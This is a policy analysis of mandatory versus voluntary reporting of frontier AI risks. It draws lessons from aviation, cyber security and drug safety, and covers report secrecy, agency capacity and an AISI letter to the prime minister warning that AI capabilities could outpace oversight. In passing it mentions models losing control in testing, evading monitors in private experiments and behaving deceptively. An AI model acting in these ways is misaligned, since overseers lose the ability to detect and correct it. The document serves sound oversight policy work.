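Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a similar paradox in which a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. When a seller is allowed to stay silent, it cannot convince buyers that it has no test results, so it might as well test. If hiding results is illegal, buyers have a reason to believe a seller who says it has none.

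A register that records only which tests developers have run would not avoid the difficulty unless developers also had a duty to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that the audience is always at least as well off when companies gather evidence in secret as when they gather it openly, because a company whose audience can see that it has not investigated can commit itself to ignorance. In the example above, a developer could openly decline the test and keep its estimate of 0.5.

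Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, used a less extreme model, in which companies sell products and can set a better price once they know the risk. A test therefore keeps some value even when companies have to publish the result, so a duty to disclose reduces testing but does not end it. The public may be better or worse off, because consumers learn the bad results that companies used to hide but miss out on some good results that companies no longer look for.

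In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, but they release only the good news. That makes the extra testing less useful to officials looking for early signs of danger, who mainly want the bad news. The extra tests could still help if developers fixed the faults they found without telling anyone, but the government would have to trust them to do so.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but in practice it can't. They point out that American rules required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables last. *Test Design*, an economics paper on certification, adds that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to prefer simple pass/fail ones. An AI developer with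 a general duty to test its models for cyberattack risk might choose an easy network, give the model one attempt and report a pass.

Europe's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to both test and report, so the main danger there is weak testing. In California, developers' quarterly reports summarise "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. That wording alone would favour a company that made no assessment, because it would have nothing to summarise. The state partly addresses this by requiring large developers to write and follow a framework for managing those risks.

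### Why real developers would still test

The developer in the example tests only to impress the government. Real developers also test to find out whether a product works, whether customers will trust it and whether thieves can misuse it. A reporting duty will not stop tests that are worth their cost for those reasons. It threatens only tests that a developer would not run for those reasons alone but would have run for the chance to publish a good result. The duty is therefore unlikely to stop tests of coding ability. It is more likely to stop expensive studies of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because they do little to improve a product.

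In the example, the developer also cannot reduce a risk after finding it. In practice, a company that tests early can often retrain the model or restrict access, then report both the fault and the repair. Legal liability gives it another reason to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, if a company must compensate every victim however careful it has been, voluntary and mandatory disclosure are equivalent, and the company still benefits from knowing the risk.

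Managers also disclose bad news more often than these theories predict. Smith attributes this to concerns about reputation, lawsuits and later sales. OpenAI's warning in August about Astra's hacking ability is hard to explain in a model where a developer only wants to look safe.

A duty to report could still make companies say less without changing how much they test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review showing a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly may help establish negligence in court. A cautious lawyer might tell engineers to discuss a worrying result in person instead of writing it down, which would leave less to report.

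### Aviation

American regulators have offered immunity to people who report near misses, withdrawn it and then offered it again. In its circular *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to punish pilots or controllers who reported near collisions they were involved in. The FAA ended this policy on 31 December 1971, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

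Three years later a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA restored limited immunity in 1975. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. Dyer explains in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* that pilots must report within 10 days to qualify for immunity. The mistake must be inadvertent and not criminal, and a pilot can use the immunity only once in five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it cannot impose a penalty. The immunity does not cover accidents, which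 operators must report to investigators.

A duty to report can work too. In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported from punishment and publicity. Failing to report and breaching confidentiality both became offences. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records that Denmark's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the additional reports concerned other, often less serious, events.

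Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the duty clearly did not stop the controllers from reporting.

American figures are harder to interpret. Reports of failures to keep aircraft properly separated rose from 1,895 in the year ending September 2011 to 4,394 the following year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the rise to a new system that protected staff from punishment and to automated reporting at some sites. The Government Accountability Office and the transport department's inspector general thought errors might also have increased. Officials who introduce AI reporting should expect the same ambiguity in the first year's totals.

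*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with protecting the reporter. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reports from liability in the same way and to set up independent investigators.

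Reports are much harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. A pilot's report is one of thousands, but only a few companies could have trained the model in a report about a new frontier system. Kolt and colleagues accept that this may defeat anonymity, and would let trusted officials see the company's name anyway. Pilots also know that radar or a controller may have recorded their mistake, which gives them a reason to seek immunity quickly, but outsiders may never detect a failed test at an AI laboratory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an aircraft's airworthiness.

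### Cyber security

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was a test of whether legal protection could produce useful information without a duty to report. It lets companies send the government "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet address or a sample of malicious code. Companies that follow the rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The government must not release the information in response to public records requests, and regulators generally cannot use it to punish the companies that shared it.

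Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to the automated system. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor had stopped sharing. Companies also could not fully rely on the protection, which lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 until Congress renewed it temporarily.

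Compulsory breach reporting has produced much larger numbers of reports. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017, and about 14,000 in the year or so after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made reporting compulsory in May 2018, according to its *GDPR: One year on* (2019). Only about 17.5% of the cases required the organisation to do anything more. Companies evidently reported many trivial breaches to be safe, which is a real drawback, but the duty did not reduce the information the regulator received.

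Congress took a similar approach for critical infrastructure in 2022. It told the US cyber security agency to write rules requiring operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The act bars courts from admitting the reports as evidence and regulators from taking enforcement action based solely on them. The agency proposed its rules in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline to finish them.

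Neither comparison fits AI closely. A company can share a threat indicator without admitting a fault because the indicator describes somebody else's attack, whereas a developer that reports deceptive behaviour by its model is describing its own product. Companies that hide data breaches run a considerable risk because the victims may find out from a bank or a criminal website, but when an AI model evades its monitors during a private experiment, there is no victim who might discover it.

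### Medicines

In Britain and the United States, reporting a suspected side effect of a drug is voluntary for doctors, but manufacturers must report the serious ones they learn of. Britain set up its scheme for doctors, the Yellow Card, in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster.

Doctors report only a small share of adverse drug reactions. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

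Requiring individual doctors to report adverse drug reactions does not necessarily make them do so. *Under-reporting of serious adverse drug reactions in Sweden* (2004), by Martin Bäckström and colleagues, examined hospital records in northern Sweden, where the law required doctors to report serious reactions, and found that 86% of these had gone unreported. Busy people forget, doubt that the drug was responsible or assume that the regulator already knows, and a law that nobody enforces does little to change this.

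Manufacturers do better, because they employ staff to file reports and face inspections by regulators. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure* (2015), by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic, examined 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events. About 90% reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within the required 15 days, but companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died. Even an enforced duty therefore worked least well for the most important cases. The study also could not count events that companies never reported.

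Drug trials offer more direct evidence on the economists' question about testing. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the FDA to any versions published in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. When disclosure was voluntary, companies behaved much like the developer in the example.

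The companies had run the unflattering trials even though the FDA would see the results, because they could not sell a new drug without adequate trials. They had to test and report, and the FDA could keep a product off the market. No government has quite the same power to block the release of an AI model, and designers of AI tests have no measure as settled as whether a patient recovers. Doctors also see patients independently of the manufacturer, whereas only the developer can observe an unreleased model.

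Evidence from all three industries gives little support to the idea that a duty to report, by itself, makes organisations say less. Reports rose sharply in Denmark and Britain when reporting became compulsory. There is much less evidence on whether a duty makes organisations test less. Developers can choose whether to look for a dangerous ability, whereas pilots and hospitals do not choose whether a near miss or a side effect will happen. Governments should therefore take the risk of reduced testing more seriously than the risk of reduced disclosure.

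### Protecting the report but not the harm

Companies would lose less by reporting if prosecutors and claimants could not use the report against them. The 2022 US law protects the report itself, but investigators can still use facts they find elsewhere. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses.

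Immunity for the incident would go too far, because a company that didn't have to pay for the damage its model did would have less reason to test the model. Liability is one of the few incentives in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis that work whether or not disclosure is compulsory, and immunity would remove it. Aviation's limits on immunity also fit AI companies badly. A pilot can use the immunity once in five years, but OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. If the state had excused all of them in return for reports, it would have given up most of its influence over the company's safety practices, but excusing only one would have left OpenAI with no protection for the rest. The state can avoid both problems by protecting each report and leaving the company responsible for any harm.

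*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar conditions for outside testers. It would protect good-faith testing under disclosed rules and stop companies from closing legitimate testers' accounts, but it would not protect researchers who misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise these protections by contract without waiting for a law. Officials could then compare a company's results with those of outside testers.

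### When penalties for silence work

The draft paper *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies a seller who owes damages if someone discovers that he withheld bad news. The damages are *β* times the amount the buyer overpaid, and the chance of discovery is *q*. If the seller keeps the original payment, the damages change his choice between speaking and staying silent at a given price only if *qβ* is greater than 1. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the damages would have to exceed ten times what he gained by hiding the news to change his choice.

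Dye also finds that larger damages can make sellers disclose less. Buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if they expect compensation for any deception, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the state would avoid this effect because buyers would not receive it.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that companies at risk of being sued for hiding bad news publish less good news. It still concludes that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to investors. Officials would probably welcome a similar drop in good news from AI developers. If developers reliably reported serious problems, officials could treat silence as mildly reassuring and would have fewer self-promotional reports to read.

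Personal penalties may influence a company more than a fine. In 2016, while Uber was under federal investigation over an earlier breach, hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 under a programme meant for honest security researchers. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. A prosecutor has to prove that someone knew about the problem and hid it, so an engineer whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong should have no reason to fear such a law. But it might encourage managers to avoid learning about problems, which is another reason to require tests.

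### Employees as a check

Whistleblowers increase *q*, the chance of discovery. If protected employees raised *q* from one in ten to one in two, the damages in Dye's model would need to be just over twice the gain from hiding the news, instead of just over ten times.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. The figure for employees was 41% in health care, where those who reveal fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Most of the employees whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

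AI companies give their staff strong reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research showing that people are more dishonest in a group when they share a reward, and suggests that a rise in a company's market value could have that effect. It recommends anonymous surveys, protection from retaliation and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow.

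These measures work only for facts that many people know. If only five engineers have seen a test result, the company can easily guess which of them told the government. Employees can also misjudge a result outside their field, so officials would need to check what they say. But employees can reveal things that no company report will contain, such as a decision to cancel a test because of what it might find.

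### A voluntary channel beside the duty

Any legal definition of an incident will miss events that nobody foresaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems typically require businesses to report and let users or the public report voluntarily. Europe's aviation rules go further by requiring people to report listed events and giving those same people a protected way to report anything else.

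A developer could use a voluntary channel like this to report a puzzling result before it knew whether the law required a report. Officials would have to keep this channel separate from mandatory reporting, so that a company could not avoid a mandatory report by sending a vaguer voluntary one. They could still count the voluntary report as timely notice if the company supplied the required details once it understood what had happened.

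Who receives the voluntary reports would matter as much as the legal protection. The FAA had NASA collect them because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In Britain, AISI could receive the voluntary reports and a separate regulator the compulsory ones. AISI would need clear rules about what it could pass on. If developers came to believe that every voluntary report reached the regulator, they would soon send both bodies the same carefully worded document.

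## Can governments understand, protect and use what they receive?

Even when a report reaches the right recipient, it changes nothing until somebody in government has read it, decided that it matters, checked it and persuaded a minister or senior official to act. A legal duty helps most with determining who has to report and with checking the contents, and does much less to make anyone act on them.

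### Choosing who has to report

Officials need a rule for picking a few developers out of the many organisations that train AI models. Training compute is an easy filter because it is a single number that officials can check roughly against purchases of chips and electricity. Developers also have to budget for it in advance, so an estimate is available before training, when there are no test scores yet.

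A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, though, because training methods keep improving. Even at the slowest rate of improvement cited in *The Closing Window*, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match today's 10²⁶-operation model after about 25 months. Companies also keep buying more chips, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold. As a result, officials get more reports on models that no longer worry anyone and none on some smaller models that should.

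Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation after the main training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a trained model for good answers. California counts this later training towards its threshold, but not the computation used when customers run the model, although models often solve harder problems if they can work for longer. A figure fixed at the end of training therefore does not reflect what an attacker could gain by paying for longer runs or more attempts.

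| Basis of the threshold | When officials can apply it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient developers, and models that gain ability from longer use |
| Revenue | Once a year, from company accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Capability | After the first useful tests | Models whose developers tested them badly or not at all |
| Named developers | Immediately | Newcomers that officials have not noticed |

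Revenue is the easiest of these to verify, but it would miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI and had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product.

A capability threshold comes closest to what governments care about, and developers already use such thresholds themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in the original study relied on capabilities such as help with biological weapons or automated AI research. But the developer usually runs the tests, so it is the first to know that a model has crossed the threshold, and may be the only one to know. A capability threshold also cannot trigger a notice before training.

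The AI Security Institute (AISI) in effect names developers by picking systems that it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones. This works well for researchers, who can revise their choices every month. If a law let a minister list the developers it covers, the minister could leave off a favoured company or add an unpopular one, so developers would need a right of appeal.

The EU has the most adaptable arrangement. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is not that capable. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. A voluntary scheme can add a new company quickly, but only if the company agrees. A sensible law would use compute to decide which developers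 must give early notice, and capability to decide how much more they must report.

### Keeping reports secret

A full progress update would be worth stealing. Rivals could learn how a company plans to train its next model, criminals could find out which safeguards fail, and a hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

Governments have failed to protect comparable documents before. In January 2024 hackers got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a US government system that held companies' security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. The cyber security agency that ran it found no evidence of theft but had to warn the companies that their data might have been stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that holds company filings for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used unpublished financial results from it to make more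 than $4 million.

The British government cannot promise developers that its own networks are safe either. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller failure during its cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published an account a week later, which compares well with most developers. But because AISI runs dangerous agents on the open internet, it should still keep companies' confidential reports on a separate network.

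Most of the other defences are simple. Governments can limit whole reports to the few officials who need them and record each person who opens one. Officials could read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises and take away only their notes. Labels such as those in the Traffic Light Protocol help when officials have to share a report, but they depend on every recipient obeying them.

Secrets could also get out through public-records law. AISI belongs to a government department, so anyone can ask for its papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and national security. In the United States, after *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), federal courts in Washington protected confidential information more readily if a company had volunteered it. If the company had been forced to provide it, the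 government usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), so voluntary reports now have little advantage. A reporting statute can provide clearer protection by specifically exempting its reports from public-records law, as California's does.

If officials leak information that a company volunteered, the company can stop sending more. Developers with a legal duty to report lack this protection, so legislators who impose such a duty should also set penalties for officials who leak.

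### Sharing reports among US states

Secrecy can also leave a report with an office that cannot do much about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but a dangerous model could cause harm in any state. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests that New York could pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Narayan is mainly concerned about the use of models before release, and he points out that most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released.

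The proposal would spare each state from building its own secure system and let officials compare what a company told New York with what it told California. A state with no AI law of its own would also hear about a danger in time to warn its hospitals and power companies.

But every additional recipient is another place from which a report can leak. If each state office had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three offices and about 39% with fifty. A secure platform protects a document on its way to an office, but not after somebody there downloads it.

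Doing this without new legislation is also difficult, because each state has its own public-records law, which an agreement between agencies cannot override. Financial regulators have partly solved this problem through NMLS, their shared licensing system. Federal law keeps information confidential when they exchange it through NMLS, but only among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. California sends its AI reports to a disaster agency, which would probably fall outside that protection. New York could avoid much of this problem by sending a short alert to every state and the full report only to states that have a similar law and staff who can interpret the report.

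### Who reads the reports

The four main recipients have very different resources. The American one, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 100 in May 2026 | About $80 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | None; it tests models by agreement |
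| CAISSI | Not established | About $10 million a year | None; it tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Not established | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Not established for AI | Not established for AI | Receives reports, but has no general power to inspect developers or test models |

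The $80 million figure follows from WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the additional £120 million for AISI, announced on 24 October along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The £120 million adds a third to the £360 million AISI had already received, but the announcement set no period for spending it.

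More money does not guarantee more people who can assess a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has recruited very good technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and they warn the government not to overstretch these staff. The prime minister has since offered AISI's help to other countries and asked it to draft international standards, so its researchers now have several jobs besides reading what developers send.

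CAISSI has more basic problems with leadership and funding. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November, the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The draft Great American AI Act would give it $100 million a year, ten times its current funding.

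A small office is most likely to fail at triage, which means quickly sorting the reports that need attention from those that can wait. Suppose an office receives 200 incident reports a year, 10 of them serious. A good official flags 9 of the serious reports but also a fifth of the harmless ones, or 38, which leaves a manageable 47 to investigate. If a broader legal definition brought in 2,000 reports, still with only 10 serious ones, the same official would flag 407. An office that uses the broad definitions suited to horizon scanning therefore needs more staff, or a short first report that someone can read in five minutes.

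Voluntary reports are easier to sort because the company has already chosen what it thinks is worth sending. That is also their main fault.

Checking reports takes much longer than sorting them, and mandatory reporting makes checking easier if the law lets officials see the records behind a report. AISI has the skill to check developers' claims but no right to see the evidence. The Commission has that right but is still new to using it. OES lacks both the skill and the right, so it will mostly have to trust companies' summaries.

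The Trump administration says it also wants to check developers' compliance. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its task force on AI, said in October that developers must notify the government when problems arise. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he added that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards and that officials keep the power to verify compliance. With $10 million a year, CAISSI could not verify much itself.

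Shared tools would make these budgets go further. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. If developers also ran their tests in Inspect, an official could rerun a test that gave a suspicious result without rebuilding it first.

### Combining reports and passing on the warning

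Government analysts can compare a developer's report with information that no company has. If a developer reports that its model can help plan an attack, for example, an intelligence analyst may know which groups are trying to plan one. In October 2023 the British government published a paper on the risks of generative AI that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. AISI now works with the national security agencies on emerging threats.

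In November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones implied that a match for Claude Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and November. The rise in reports fits that forecast but only weakly confirms it. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports. The attackers may have used other models, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI.

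Mandatory reports in a common format are easier to combine, as long as the law allows officials to pass them on. Voluntary agreements can restrict sharing just as much, since a company may give AISI a test result on condition that nobody else sees it.

Where analysts work in government determines who hears their warnings. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House in October, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would bring them closer to decision-makers, but critics fear that political staff could soften their findings. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. AISI publishes much of its work, so ministers who ignore a warning know that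 journalists and MPs can read it too.

### When warnings changed decisions

Officials have acted quickly when a warning was specific and the remedy was already available. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites, without needing a new law or a long debate, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

Early access changed American policy in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before Britain's AISI received them. The Americans used advance information much as horizon scanners would hope, but their decision deprived the British of the same advantage. California used what OpenAI told state investigators to seek penalties for past events instead of preparing for new ones.

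More general warnings have produced less. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that no bill had appeared, and there is still none. In September 2026, Burnham faced questions in Parliament after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone and Anthropic withheld a model from AISI. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security and invited MPs to join the discussion, but he announced no new duty on developers.

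The attack on the DWP came more than seven months after AISI issued security advice with its Mythos Preview results. The attack does not prove that the department ignored this advice, because a well-run organisation can still be hacked and the investigation is unfinished. But Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences only after the attack. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises a review of whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services, a question ministers could have settled when they introduced the bill a year earlier.

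Britain had a similar experience with pandemics. In 2016 a government exercise called Cygnus found that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe flu pandemic. Officials had still not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when Covid-19 arrived, and more information from virus researchers would not have fixed that.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The clearest recent example of a warning reaching the top of government is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Burnham dated 29 November 2026, which his office published the next day. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote that they believed, though they remained highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.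 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell relied on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. Inc. Russia gives the main figures. Under human supervision, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

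These numbers show a rapid change, but they are hard to interpret. Agents can spend hours on experiments that nobody needs, so a twelvefold increase in their work does not mean a twelvefold increase in useful research. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares, though the company's real costs are presumably lower. Much of the data consisted of the developers' own assessments, and AISI had no legal power to inspect the records behind them.

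The letter also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data and the difficulty AI systems have in interpreting ambiguous results. De Zoete and Burnikell were worried about even partial automation. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to let other AI systems review them, and a fault those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

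Burnham responded quickly. He read the central warning to a committee of MPs, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He wants developers to be open, to report incidents and to have independent experts check how they manage risks. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

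It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The attack on the DWP had happened only days before, and AISI had written publicly in October that risks were emerging earlier, during AI development. Downing Street's announcement also lists £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that money came from the October Budget, a month before the letter.

Voluntary disclosure got the prime minister's attention but has not closed the gap described in the letter. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments could learn what AI can do much too late. Burnham asked companies to be transparent but did not require it, and AISI's standards for monitoring, automated research and risk management will also be voluntary. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued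 in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the letter also warns that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once the process has begun. Ministers would then have little time for debate, so they would do better to decide beforehand what evidence would make them act and what they would do. Many developers have published such plans for their own models, but Downing Street's response sets no such trigger for the government. Burnham has said that waiting for the Manchester summit, on 27 and 28 November 2027, would be too late. If METR's four-month doubling time for task length holds until then, models will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as they could when he received the letter.
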